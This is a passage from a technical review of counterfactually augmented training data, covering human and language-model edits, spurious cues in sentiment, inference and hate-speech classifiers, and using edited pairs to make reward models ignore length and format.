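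The classifiers' results were consistent with the counts. An SVM trained on 1,707 original reviews got 80.0% of original test reviews right but only 51.0% of revised ones, no better than guessing. Trained on the revisions instead, it got 58.3% of the originals and 91.2% of the revised reviews right. Trained on both, it got 83.7% and 87.3%, and words such as "horror", "romantic" and "script" were no longer among its strongest features.

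The team also measured how well models could predict a review's verdict from the unedited text alone. They deleted the edited passages from the original training reviews, which left text compatible with either verdict, and trained models on what remained. On complete test reviews, the SVM still reached 57.8% accuracy and two other simple models reached about 60%. BERT got 49.2%, no better than chance.

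### Results against the same amount of ordinary data

Pooling doubles the size of the training set, which could improve a model by itself. The fair comparison is therefore with an equally large set of originals. For BERT, the results in percent were:

| Task and test data | Originals only | Originals and revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (3,400 training reviews) | | |
| IMDb, original | 90.2 | 88.5 |
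| IMDb, revised | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |
| Inference (8,300 training pairs) | | |
| SNLI, original | 77.8 | 73.5 |
| SNLI, revised premises | 44.6 | 64.6 |
| SNLI, revised hypotheses | 66.1 | 69.6 |

Training on the edited pairs lowers accuracy somewhat on the original source, where the old cues still work, and improves it elsewhere. Models trained on the pairs did better in 14 of 15 comparisons across five kinds of model and the three outside sources of sentiment data. The gain on Amazon can't have much to do with horror films, since the test reviews were about products such as appliances and gift cards. It would have to involve less conspicuous cues, such as "my" and "minutes", or better use of the opinion words.

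The 20-point gain on revised premises is the largest in the table but not the most informative. Workers with the same instructions wrote both the training and the test revisions, so a model could improve by getting used to their style. Still, more unedited data did not produce the same improvement on revised premises, where BERT reached only 54.3% after training on 500,000 original sentence pairs. On revised hypotheses, that model reached 74.3%, higher than the model trained on edited pairs.

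This is partly because the label of many SNLI pairs can be guessed from the hypothesis alone. A smaller network that was given only the hypotheses got 60.2% on the original test after training on 8,300 original pairs, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label. When it was trained on 8,300 pairs, a mix of edited and original, it got 44.0%. Each original hypothesis now appeared with three premises and a different label for each, so the label could not be determined from the hypothesis alone.

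The gains on outside sentiment data are less certain. The test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative examples. When Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues balanced them, BERT's advantage from training on edited pairs shrank from 5.1 to 3.3 points on Amazon and from 4.1 to 2.3 on Yelp, but grew from 3.6 to 10.2 on Twitter.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, repeated the comparison with the same edited reviews and ten random seeds. BERT scored 86.4% on Amazon whether it was trained on originals or on an equal amount of edited pairs. On Yelp, training on originals did better, 91.0% to 89.9%. Edited pairs still did better by 1.6 points on Twitter and by 3.2 on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. Compared with the 2020 results, BERT trained on originals had improved by about 6 points on both Amazon and Yelp, while BERT trained on edited pairs had barely changed. Much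 of the early gain may therefore have come from comparing against a poorly trained baseline. For inference, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found that training on counterfactually augmented SNLI data did not yield better generalization than training on unaugmented data.

All these models are small by 2026 standards, and the researchers fine-tuned them on a few thousand examples. BERT, which had the most pretraining, also had the least to gain. It lost only 5 points when the test reviews were revised, while an SVM trained on 1,707 original reviews lost 29. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a current large language model would benefit from the same pairs.

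### Recognising the revisions

Edited text may differ from ordinary text in ways other than its label. To check this, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones. Its accuracy was 77.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same test for inference pairs, accuracy was 64.8% for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses, close to the 66.7% from always choosing the larger group.

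The result for reviews casts doubt on the cancellation argument, which considers only one word at a time. A flexible model could learn that "horror" means negative in a review that looks original and positive in one that looks revised. In the example with 80 and 20 reviews, suppose the model recognises the source 77.3% of the time, regardless of the label. This rule gets 0.773 × 0.8 + 0.227 × 0.2, or about 66%, of the horror reviews right, even though the pooled counts of positive and negative reviews are equal. On new, unedited reviews, the model would again treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review. BERT can represent such a rule, unlike an SVM that only adds up separate word weights.

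The experiment doesn't show that the sentiment model did this. The team trained the detector specifically to find revisions, and a model learning sentiment has easier cues to use. But high accuracy on both original and revised IMDb reviews doesn't rule it out, because a model that treated the two sources differently would also score well on both. Contrast sets, which are small groups of edited test examples, give a more direct check if they include reviews in which only the genre changes.

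### Using the link between partners

Pooling the originals and revisions discards some of the information the editors provided, because training shuffles the examples and the model never sees which revision belongs to which original. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel, 2020) uses these pairings to supervise the direction in which the model's answer should change.

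Let x be the vector that represents a negative review and x′ the vector for its positive revision. The difference d = x′ − x is the change that the editor made. The gradient g of the model's positive score at x is the direction in which that score rises fastest. Gradient supervision adds a penalty for any angle between the two:

L = 1 − (g · d) / (‖g‖ ‖d‖).

The penalty is zero when g and d point the same way. Training minimises the ordinary loss on the labels plus λL, where the developer chooses the weight λ. Each training step needs two extra backward passes through the network.

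The earlier classifier gives "superb" a weight of +3, "dull" −3 and "horror" −1, so it labels "A dull horror film" and "A superb horror film" correctly but still penalises the genre. Suppose we describe each review by two numbers, the first +1 for "superb" or −1 for "dull", and the second 1 if "horror" occurs. The two reviews are then (−1, 1) and (1, 1), so their difference d is (2, 0), while the gradient g is (3, −1). The cosine of the angle between d and g is 0.95, which gives a penalty of 0.05. The penalty falls to zero only when "horror" has no weight, so one label-flipping pair can push the model to ignore the genre word, which the labels alone did not do.

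The penalty treats everything the editor left unchanged alike, including relevant features that didn't need changing. There are probably many of these, since editors agreed on only a quarter of the positions. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) analyses such incomplete edits, which are also a problem for pooling.

Gradient supervision improved on pooling in the original tests. On IMDb, accuracy rose from 82.0% to 83.8% on original reviews and from 88.7% to 91.2% on revised ones. The gains on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp were between 0.8 and 2.3 points. The tests used a very simple model that averaged word vectors over at most 32 tokens (words or punctuation marks) of each review, so it missed most of a long review.

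As a control, Teney and colleagues linked examples at random instead of with their true partners. For sentiment, this reduced the model to guessing, so the right links clearly matter there. They mattered less for inference. On MultiNLI, a more varied set of sentence pairs, the model scored 42.4% with pooling, 46.8% with true partners and 45.7% with random partners, so most of the gain evidently came from having some constraint on the gradient, whatever its direction. For a test on photographs, a program had painted single objects out of the pictures. On combinations of objects that never occurred in training, average precision rose from 56.0% to 57.7% with true partners, but only to 56.1% with random ones.

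Qiu and colleagues later compared several ways of training BERT on the edited pairs. Their own method puts partners in the same training batch and adds a contrastive loss, which pulls together the model's internal representations of examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. A review and its revision differ only in the edited words, but other reviews with the opposite label differ throughout, so the model has a reason to use more than the edits. Gradient supervision pushes the other way, towards the edited words alone. These are the average accuracies on out-of-distribution data, in percent:

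| Training method | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only, same amount of data | 85.4 | 52.4 |
| Pooled and shuffled | 86.3 | 52.7 |
| Partners in the same batch | 86.6 | 53.5 |
| Gradient supervision | 86.6 | 54.2 |
| Contrastive loss, partners in the same batch | 87.7 | 55.6 |

For sentiment, gradient supervision did no better than putting partners in the same batch. The contrastive loss helped more, but it doesn't need human edits. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, averaged 87.7% on the outside sentiment data when trained on pooled edited pairs, and 89.9% when trained on edited pairs with the contrastive loss. With a contrastive method that used only unedited reviews, it averaged 89.5%.

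## Whether models learn more from edited pairs than the edits themselves

An editor who reverses a label usually changes only some of the words that could have reversed it. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He give the example of a premise about a lady and her two children eating a pizza, which entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" in the hypothesis makes it contradict the premise. If every editor changes the verb, the number stays the same within each pair while the label changes. Spurious cues also stay the same, so a model trained on these pairs may learn to ignore numbers as well as the cues.

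### Incomplete edits in a linear model

Joshi and He make the argument precise with a linear model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each feature xᵢ equals mᵢy plus Gaussian noise, so mᵢ is the feature's mean in positive examples. Suppose that two relevant features have a mean of 1, a spurious cue has a mean of 0.5, and the noise is independent with variance 1. Least squares, which chooses the weights with the smallest squared error, gives

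w = Cov(x, x)⁻¹ Cov(x, y) = m / (1 + ‖m‖²),

where m is the vector of the three means. The weights are 0.31 for each relevant feature and 0.15 for the cue. The formula already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more examples would not remove the cue.

An edit shifts some of the features and reverses the label. The shift that best fits the new label is −2mᵢy, which turns a typical value of +1 into −1. If editors shift only the first relevant feature, the average examples look like this:

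| Example | Label | Relevant feature 1 | Relevant feature 2 | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Its revision | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Original | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Its revision | +1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

The first relevant feature agrees with the label in every row. The second relevant feature and the cue both average zero under each label, and neither correlates with the first feature, so least squares gives both a weight of zero. If the editors shift both relevant features, each of them gets a weight of 1/3 and the cue still gets zero. This is the robust model, which least squares would choose if it had only the relevant features. Complete edits therefore recover the robust model even if nobody knows what the cue is.

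Suppose the cue reverses at test time, so that its mean in positive examples is −0.5. A model with weights w is then right with probability Φ(w·t / ‖w‖), where t is the vector of test means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the model without edits, this is Φ(1.75/1.5), or 87.8%. The table also includes a stronger cue, whose mean changes from 1.5 to −1.5. All these accuracies were calculated for this text and do not come from the paper.

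| Training data | Cue mean 0.5 | Cue mean 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 87.8% | 45.2% |
| One relevant feature edited | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Both relevant features edited | 92.1% | 92.1% |

With the weak cue, incomplete edits lower accuracy overall, because losing a relevant feature reduces it more than removing the cue raises it. With the strong cue, they keep accuracy from falling below chance. The loss and the gain are equal at a cue mean of about 0.66. If the weak cue still predicts the label at test time, the model without edits is the most accurate of the three, at 93.3%.

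The paper's proposition instead concerns the average squared difference between a model's output and the robust model's output when the cue is unrelated to the label. It assumes unit noise and mean vectors of squared length 1 for both the relevant features and the cue. Let a be the edited features' share of the relevant features' squared length. According to the proposition, incomplete edits do worse than no edits if a is below about 0.767. But the paper's definitions give an average squared difference of 1/6 without edits and (1 − a)/(2(1 + a)) with incomplete edits, so incomplete edits do worse only if a is below 0.5. With either threshold, editing too few of the relevant features can be worse than editing none.

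Qiu and colleagues make the same argument for cross-entropy loss. Let p be the predicted probability of "positive" for a positive review, and q the same probability for its negative revision. In their one-layer model, the gradient for the weights on the unedited features is (p + q − 1) times those features. If an untrained model gives both reviews a probability of 0.5, this gradient is zero, while the gradient for the weights on the edited features is large. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) calls this neglect of relevant unedited features the "myopia phenomenon".

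### Edit types left out of training

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He sorted the human edits of SNLI sentence pairs into six edit types using linguistic rules. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 700 originals and their 700 revisions, and tested it on all six. The baseline was RoBERTa fine-tuned on 1,400 unedited examples. These are the mean accuracies over five random seeds, in percent:

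| Tested on | Unedited data | Word replacements | Insertions | Phrase replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replacements | 75.2 | 79.7 | 67.8 | 77.1 |
| Insertions | 74.9 | 68.6 | 79.3 | 76.4 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.8 | 71.5 | 70.5 | 75.3 |
| Numbers and quantities | 74.4 | 69.9 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| Negations | 69.3 | 66.0 | 55.0 | 66.8 |
| Deletions | 65.8 | 61.8 | 69.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but 55.0% on negations, 14 points below a baseline trained on unedited data. Deletions were the only other edit type on which it beat the baseline, perhaps because a deletion is an insertion in reverse. Training on phrase replacements transferred better to other edit types, which Joshi and He attribute to the breadth of that category.

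The negation test had only 80 examples, and the baseline came from a single sample of SNLI. An appendix averages the baseline over five samples, which lowers it to 66.8% on negations. Against this average, models trained on word or phrase replacements do at least as well on every edit type as models trained on unedited data. Only models trained on insertions still do much worse, scoring 57.8% on negations. The evidence that edits can make a model worse on other edit types therefore comes mostly from training on insertions.

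The deficit also disappeared when edits made up a small part of a larger training set. With 7,000 examples, a tenth of them edited, the model trained with insertions and the unedited baseline both scored 77.3% on negations. Joshi and He found something similar on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, after replacing 683 of its 9,427 training examples with edited ones. The edits improved accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons on edit types absent from the edited training examples. For example, training with word replacements raised accuracy on changed numbers and quantities from 61.0% to 70.8%.

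A plausible explanation is that the relevant features left unedited still predicted the label in the ordinary examples. But ordinary examples preserve spurious cues in the same way, as the unequal mixture of film reviews showed. Adding more ordinary examples to protect relevant features therefore also makes the edits less effective at removing spurious cues.

Using more edit types avoids some of this trade-off. Accuracy on MNLI, the out-of-distribution data used by Joshi and He, rose when they increased the number of edit types and kept the training set the same size. The linear model gives a similar result. Suppose half the editors shift the first relevant feature and half shift the second. Both features then get a weight of 0.26, and the cue gets a weight of −0.11. If the cue is unrelated to the label at test time, this model reaches 91.3% accuracy, close to the 92.1% from complete edits,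 although no single edit is complete.

Collecting more pairs doesn't necessarily add new types of edit. Models trained on edited SNLI data were more accurate on MNLI than models trained on unedited data only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. With larger training sets, accuracy levelled off for the models trained on edited data, and those trained on unedited data became more accurate. On BoolQ, adding more edited data reduced performance on questions from another dataset. Joshi and He suspect that workers kept making the same kinds of edit, while new unedited examples kept adding new relevant features.

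### Cues that the editors add

Pooling originals and revisions cancels cues in the words that editors leave alone, but it can't cancel cues that the editors introduce. For example, editors can quickly turn an entailment into a contradiction by inserting "not". If many of them do this, "not" becomes a sign of contradiction, even though plenty of true hypotheses contain it.

Joshi and He found that, among SNLI examples with a negation word in the hypothesis, contradictions were already the largest class in the original data and made up a larger share in the human-edited data. They then tested models on MNLI examples that contained a negation word but were not contradictions. Models trained on the edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same amount of unedited data. In a second test, a program added "and false is not true" to each hypothesis, which doesn't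 change the correct label. Accuracy was 49.6% with edited data and 57.5% with unedited data.

The edits also strengthened the link between word overlap and entailment. When over 90% of the words in a hypothesis also appeared in the premise, the label was entailment more often in the edited data than in the originals. The effect on the models is unclear, because both kinds of model scored below 10% on a challenge set designed to expose this cue.

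Reward models have a related problem. Srivastava and colleagues point out that rewriting an answer to improve one real quality can inadvertently change spurious attributes too. For example, a more accurate answer may also be longer. This is partly why they added pairs labelled as ties. They built some of these from their own rewritten answers, so that the ties covered the attributes the rewriting had changed.

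### Equal numbers and equal costs

The most direct negative result comes from Huang, Liu and Bowman, who fine-tuned RoBERTa on 8,300 examples from the edited SNLI collection, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, or on only the 1,700 originals from the edited collection. Training on the edited collection gave better results on MNLI than training on its originals alone, but no better than training on the same number of ordinary examples. On the test with "and false is not true", it gave worse results than training on even the 1,700 originals, so adding the revisions hurt performance there.

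They suggest that a lack of variety explains part of this. A revision repeats most of its original's words, so it adds less new text than an ordinary example does. The 8,300 ordinary examples contained about 60,200 different four-word sequences, compared with 42,500 in the edited collection and 21,500 in its originals alone.

If edits are cheaper than new examples, though, comparing equal numbers of each understates the value of edits. *More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) therefore compared them at equal cost. Workers changed BoolQ questions by adding or removing up to four words, and other workers checked the answers. If a new question costs 1 and an edit costs r, a cluster of one question and three edits costs 1 + 3r. A budget of 1,500 pays for 1,500 new questions. The same budget pays for about 536 clusters, or roughly 2,140 questions, at r = 0.6, and 375 clusters,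 or 1,500 questions, at r = 1.

When an edit cost 60% as much as a new question (r = 0.6), RoBERTa trained on clusters of questions and their edits was more accurate than RoBERTa trained on independent questions. The gain was about 9% on questions that experts had edited and about 4.5% on questions from another dataset, though the second test had only 260 questions. When edits and new questions cost the same (r = 1), there was roughly no difference. The advantage at lower prices therefore comes from having more examples, not from edited questions being more informative than new ones. The result at r = 1 is still useful to a developer with few original questions, since 375 questions and their edits did about as well as 1,500 independent questions.

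The relative price of an edit is uncertain. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and compared this with a typical $0.60 for writing a new one, which gives r = 0.33, but they didn't know what the original BoolQ questions had cost. Huang, Liu and Bowman cite later work in which editing took about as long as writing. If so, r is close to 1 and edits save little or no money.

### Random words as a test of the edits

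Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues defended edited pairs by testing whether people had identified the right words. In film reviews, replacing the edited words with random ones had reduced accuracy on Yelp much more than replacing the others. They repeated the experiment on SNLI pairs in which people had highlighted the words that justified the label. BERT had to distinguish entailments from contradictions, so guessing would give about 50%. Its accuracy, in percent, was:

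| Test data | No words replaced in training | Highlighted words replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6 | 71.9 | 85.4 |
| SNLI, revised premises | 72.7 | 51.4 | 70.4 |
| SNLI, revised hypotheses | 84.7 | 53.2 | 79.2 |
| MNLI, matched set | 75.6 | 53.3 | 70.8 |

Part of the contrast comes from the selection of examples. The team used only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and they acknowledge that in many of these the highlighted words outnumbered the rest, so replacing them removed more text than replacing the others. The film reviews don't have this problem, because most of their words were unedited. When a program chose the words in the reviews using a model's attention or gradients, the expected pattern did not appear, so the human choices seem to contain information that these automatic methods missed.

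Replacing the human editors with style-transfer programs, which rewrite a text to reverse its sentiment, also worked poorly. BERT trained on originals and human revisions scored 83.3% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on the same number of reviews, all originals. When style-transfer programs made the revisions instead, it scored between 61.8% and 78.4% across the four programs tested. The benefit of the human edits therefore can't come just from adding altered reviews with the opposite label.

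These experiments are good evidence that the edited words are relevant, which Joshi and He accept, but not that the unedited words are irrelevant. BERT's accuracy also fell when the team replaced the unedited words. The linear model behind the defence has only one relevant feature, so its edits cannot be incomplete. Joshi and He assume several relevant features, which seems more realistic for a long review or a sentence pair, and so reach a different conclusion.

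### Sexism and hate speech

Sexism and hate speech show what happens when the edited word is relevant only in context. Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, trained BERT and a simpler word-weighting model on original posts or on an equal number of original and revised posts. They measured macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights both classes equally. The results for BERT were:

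| Task | Same source, originals | Same source, with revisions | Other source, originals | Other source, with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

As in the earlier experiments, the revisions lowered scores on the original source and raised them elsewhere. Opinion words and gendered words replaced "script" and "football" among the simpler model's most important features.

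However, the revisions didn't make the models less sensitive to harmless changes. When a program replaced words with synonyms, the hate speech score fell from 0.93 to 0.85 for the model trained with revisions, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the one trained without them. Sen and colleagues conclude that such changes hurt neither kind of model more than the other, but that doesn't fit this result. The model trained with revisions may have learned to rely on particular offensive words and missed their synonyms.

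The sexism data was also weak because its revisions went only from sexist to non-sexist, and about 79% of them changed a gendered word. For example, one editor made "Females should not commentate on sport" harmless by replacing "Females" with "AI". A model could fit these pairs by treating any mention of women as a sign of sexism.

In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) tested this on posts that mention gender or another identity. When trained with revised posts, BERT wrongly flagged 37% of the harmless posts in one sexism test, up from 16% without them. False alarms increased in seven of eight comparisons across two tasks, two models and two test sets. The exception was BERT on a hate-speech test, where false alarms fell from 24% to 8%. Many of the hate-speech revisions had changed emotional words, and the model became better at recognising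 statements such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless.

The increase may not be entirely due to a misunderstanding of gendered words. In the sexism test, BERT also missed fewer sexist posts, 33% instead of 64%, so the revisions had made it more likely to flag posts in general. Adjusting both models to flag the same share of posts would separate the two effects. But false alarms also depended on the type of edit, and were generally highest when the revisions all changed gendered or identity words. For hate speech, a mixture of edit types reduced false alarms without lowering the overall score, which agrees with Joshi and He's result that variety helps.

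### Why the studies disagree

The positive and negative studies used different tasks. A film review can express an opinion in many places, and editors often changed several of them. Sen and colleagues found that 98% of the sentiment revisions changed an emotional word and 75% changed a negation, so most changed both. An edit to a short SNLI sentence may change one verb or number and leave unchanged everything else that could have reversed the label. Sentiment edits are therefore probably closer to the complete edits of the linear model.

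The test sets also differed in how much the cues changed from training. A genre cue from film reviews is of little use for reviews of kitchen appliances, but MNLI was collected in a similar way to SNLI, so some of SNLI's cues probably still work there. In the linear model, incomplete edits help only if the cue they remove would have harmed predictions enough at test time.

The baseline also matters. Edits usually help when a developer adds them to a fixed set of originals, as they did for Huang, Liu and Bowman. Comparing edits with new originals is a harder test, and the results favour edits when the training set is small or the model is weaker. In Joshi and He's experiments, training on edited SNLI data improved BERT's performance on MNLI but not that of RoBERTa, which had more pretraining. A better pretrained model may already use relevant features that a weaker one can learn only from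 edits.

Retests on the language models of 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models "has received limited attention". Recent experiments mostly use edits written by language models. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) starts with the word pairs most strongly tied to a label and has a language model write examples in which they appear with a different label. This addresses those word pairs, but the model edits only the premise, so the edits may still be incomplete.

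*Macro* (2026) compares fine-tuning with and without generated edits on two multilingual classification datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement over the untuned model, and the edits from one of the generators lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. Those scores are for the original test sets, where even useful edits often reduce accuracy. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) tests on human-edited examples, which are more relevant here, and reports that augmentation generally improved robustness on one dataset, SIB200. To find out whether a current model learns more than the edits themselves, someone would have to repeat Joshi and He's experiment on that model, training on some edit types and testing on the others.

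## Having a language model write the edits

A language model can revise an example in seconds, whereas the film-review editors needed minutes. A developer can therefore edit an entire training set, request several different edits of every example, and start again with better instructions if the first batch is poor. The developer still has to check whether the model made the requested change and left the rest alone.

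### From a prompt to a training pair

Polyjuice (2021), an early generator, is a version of GPT-2 that edits sentences. The user picks one of eight control codes, such as negation, and gets back a sentence whose label may have changed. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) cites a failure rate of 40% to 63%, depending on the task, so people had to relabel the output. DISCO (2023) used the much larger GPT-3 to propose rewrites, and a second model, trained on the task, to discard those with the wrong label. Newer pipelines still generate and filter in separate steps, but they use written instructions instead of control codes.

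Srivastava and colleagues give all the prompts for Crome, their reward-model pipeline. The pipeline starts with a question, a better answer and a worse one. In their worked example, a user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming.

1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, names five attributes that matter for this question and gives them weights. Here it chose accuracy (0.3), completeness (0.25), clarity (0.2), format (0.15) and conciseness (0.1).
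2. It rewrites the better answer to be much worse on one attribute, and the worse answer to be much better on one, with instructions to preserve everything else. In the accuracy edit, greenhouse gases no longer trap heat but "make the sky brighter".
3. Another prompt asks whether the attribute changed significantly and everything else stayed the same. Nine of the ten edits passed. The failure was an attempt to make the worse answer more concise. Further automatic checks cover properties such as fluency.
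4. A reward model trained only on the original data predicts which answer in each pair is better. The pipeline keeps a pair only if this prediction differs from the label by more than 0.2, which removes the pairs that the model already handles well.
5. The final reward model trains on the originals and the surviving pairs, about 3.5 times as many examples as before.

Step 4 can't replace the label check in step 3, because its filter tends to keep wrong labels as well as hard examples. Suppose an edit that should have made an answer worse left it just as good. The old reward model gives each version a 50% chance of being better, but the label puts the original's chance at 100%. The filter keeps the pair in the training set because the two probabilities differ by 0.5.

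The language model's label check can also pass edits that aren't minimal. It passed one that reduced clarity but also deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases warm the planet, which made the answer less complete. It passed another that reduced conciseness by adding a chatty opening, which changed the tone. One example isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

### Machine edits compared with human edits

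Sen, Assenmacher and their colleagues compared human edits of sexist and hateful posts with edits by Polyjuice, ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Flan-T5, a smaller open model. For the post "I do not like female engineering teachers", Polyjuice produced "I do not like female managers teachers", which is ungrammatical and still sexist. ChatGPT wrote "I do not have a preference for female or male engineering teachers", which removes the sexism but changes most of the sentence.

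Two of the researchers then labelled 100 edits from each generator for each task without looking at the originals. The rates below for Flan-T5 and Polyjuice are calculated from the overall rates and those for ChatGPT.

| Editor | Average edit in tokens, sexism | Average edit in tokens, hate speech | Label not flipped, sexism | Label not flipped, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.4 | 6.7 | checked beforehand | checked beforehand |
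| ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 | 14% | 42% |
| Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | about 79%, with Polyjuice | about 84%, with Polyjuice |
| Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 | about 79%, with Flan-T5 | about 84%, with Flan-T5 |

The team trained RoBERTa on the same amount of data in each condition and tested it on several outside datasets. Human edits gave the best results for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits did best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones, while those from Flan-T5 and Polyjuice did poorly.

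The comparison reflected checking as well as editing skill, because the human edits had passed a manual check and the machine edits had not. The team left the machine edits unchecked to see how well a fully automatic pipeline would do. ChatGPT's hate-speech edits did almost as well as the human ones even with 42% of the labels wrong, so filtering them might have closed the gap. The generators are also three years old, and newer models probably flip the label more reliably. Developers should still measure this on their own task, because ChatGPT's error rate was three times as high for hate speech as for sexism.

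Pointwise V-information can help people find mislabelled edits without reading them all. It uses the probability that a trained model gives to the recorded label, with and without the text as input. The score is the base-2 logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. If the probability is 50% without the text and 13% with it, the score is about −1.9, which suggests that the label is wrong. One edit by Flan-T5 scored −1.91. It replaced "more" with "less" to give "Men are less willing to take risks than women", which is still a stereotype. Correctly labelled but unusual examples can also score low, so it's better to use the score to choose which edits people check than to delete edits automatically.

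Label-preserving edits need the opposite check, that nothing relevant has changed. Aliyu, Chibuike and colleagues (2025), in *When Distributions Shifts*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase Yoruba and Igbo tweets while preserving their sentiment, and had people correct some of the difficult cases, such as proverbs and sarcasm. They trained a simple classifier on the originals, the paraphrases or an equal mixture of the two. On the test set, the mixture raised accuracy from 68.0% to 68.9% in Yoruba but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.8% in Igbo.

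The validation results suggest why. A classifier trained on the original Igbo tweets lost almost 12 points when tested on paraphrases, compared with about 2 points in Yoruba. The Igbo paraphrases must have differed more from the originals, but people who read Igbo would have to judge whether the meaning changed or only the wording. Differences of one point could also be chance, so the safer conclusion is that the same prompt can produce edits of very different quality in two languages.

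### Three ways the generator can change the instruction

A developer who lets the generator choose the attributes also lets it determine what should matter. In the global-warming example, the generator treated format and conciseness as real qualities, although formatting and length are typical spurious cues. Format is a sensible choice there because the user asked for a table. But pairs that reward conciseness also teach the reward model to prefer shorter answers, which is a mistake if the developer wanted length to have no effect. The developer can catch this before the editing starts by reading the attribute lists and counting how often each attribute occurs. After the editing, people can check a sample of the edits by labeling them without seeing the intended labels.

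The generator may also make the same kind of edit over and over. ChatGPT, like the human editors, tended to make sexist posts harmless by deleting gendered words, which risks the same false alarms. Small edits are also a problem. One of the three sample paraphrases in Aliyu and colleagues' paper changes only one word of a Yoruba tweet. Developers can detect low variety by sorting the edits into types and counting distinct phrases. They can check whether low variety has affected the trained model by testing it on edit types left out of training, as Joshi and He did with human edits. One advantage of using a language model is that developers can ask it for the missing types.

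The generator's style can become a new cue if it appears mostly with one label. In the sexism experiment, the edits again only turned sexist examples into non-sexist ones. Edits made up a quarter of the training data, and the two labels were equally common, so half of the non-sexist examples were ChatGPT's edits. A classifier could have learned to label polite, tidy sentences in ChatGPT's style as non-sexist, regardless of their content.

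To check for this, a developer can train a second classifier to tell generated text from original text, as Kaushik and colleagues did for human revisions. If it can tell them apart, the developer can then have the generator paraphrase new posts without changing their labels. If the sexism classifier's predictions shift towards "not sexist", that classifier is using the generator's style.

Crome reduces this risk by editing in both directions. Gemini writes the winning answer when it improves a bad one and the losing answer when it damages a good one. If similar numbers of both kinds survive the filters, its style appears about equally often in winning and losing answers, as with pooled human edits. Srivastava and colleagues also point to RATE (2024), a method for measuring how an attribute affects a reward model's scores. RATE compares rewrites with rewrites of those rewrites, so both texts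 contain the generator's quirks.

### Telling a reward model what to ignore

Reward models are a good test of generated edits because a reward model's errors have serious consequences. Training a chatbot on the model's scores, or using them to choose among the chatbot's answers, favours whatever the reward model overrates. If the reward model gives extra points for bulleted lists, the chatbot will produce more of them.

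Let s₁ and s₂ be the scores of two answers to the same question. In the standard Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the first answer is better is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If an edit makes a correct answer wrong, the original should win, and the loss is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ is the original's score. If an edit only changes the length, format or tone, and the question doesn't call for a particular one, the answers should tie. With d = s₁ − s₂, the loss for a tie is

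−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)].

Suppose the reward model adds 2 points for bullet points. For two answers with the same content, one of them bulleted, the loss is 1.13. It falls to its minimum of 0.69 only when the scores are equal, so training pushes the model to drop the bonus. (The Crome paper prints this term with the opposite sign, which must be a slip, because minimising it would push tied scores apart.)

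A developer who writes such ties directly has to know which cues to vary. The three main methods differ in how much the developer has to specify.

### Training on paraphrases and testing on other changes

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. The transformations, such as adding quotation marks, typos or irrelevant text, were designed not to change which answer was better. One of them exposed a cue in RewardBench's maths questions, where every correct answer gives the result in a LaTeX box and every wrong answer puts it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the formats cut one reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

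They then trained a reward model with a consistency loss that penalised it for scoring an answer and its paraphrase differently. Paraphrasing was the only change they used in this training. Each cell below gives the result for an ordinary reward model, then for the one trained with the penalty. Accuracies are in percent and drops in percentage points.

| Category | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, transformed | Drop from paraphrasing | Drop from other changes |
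|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 90.5 | 78.3 → 82.6 | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
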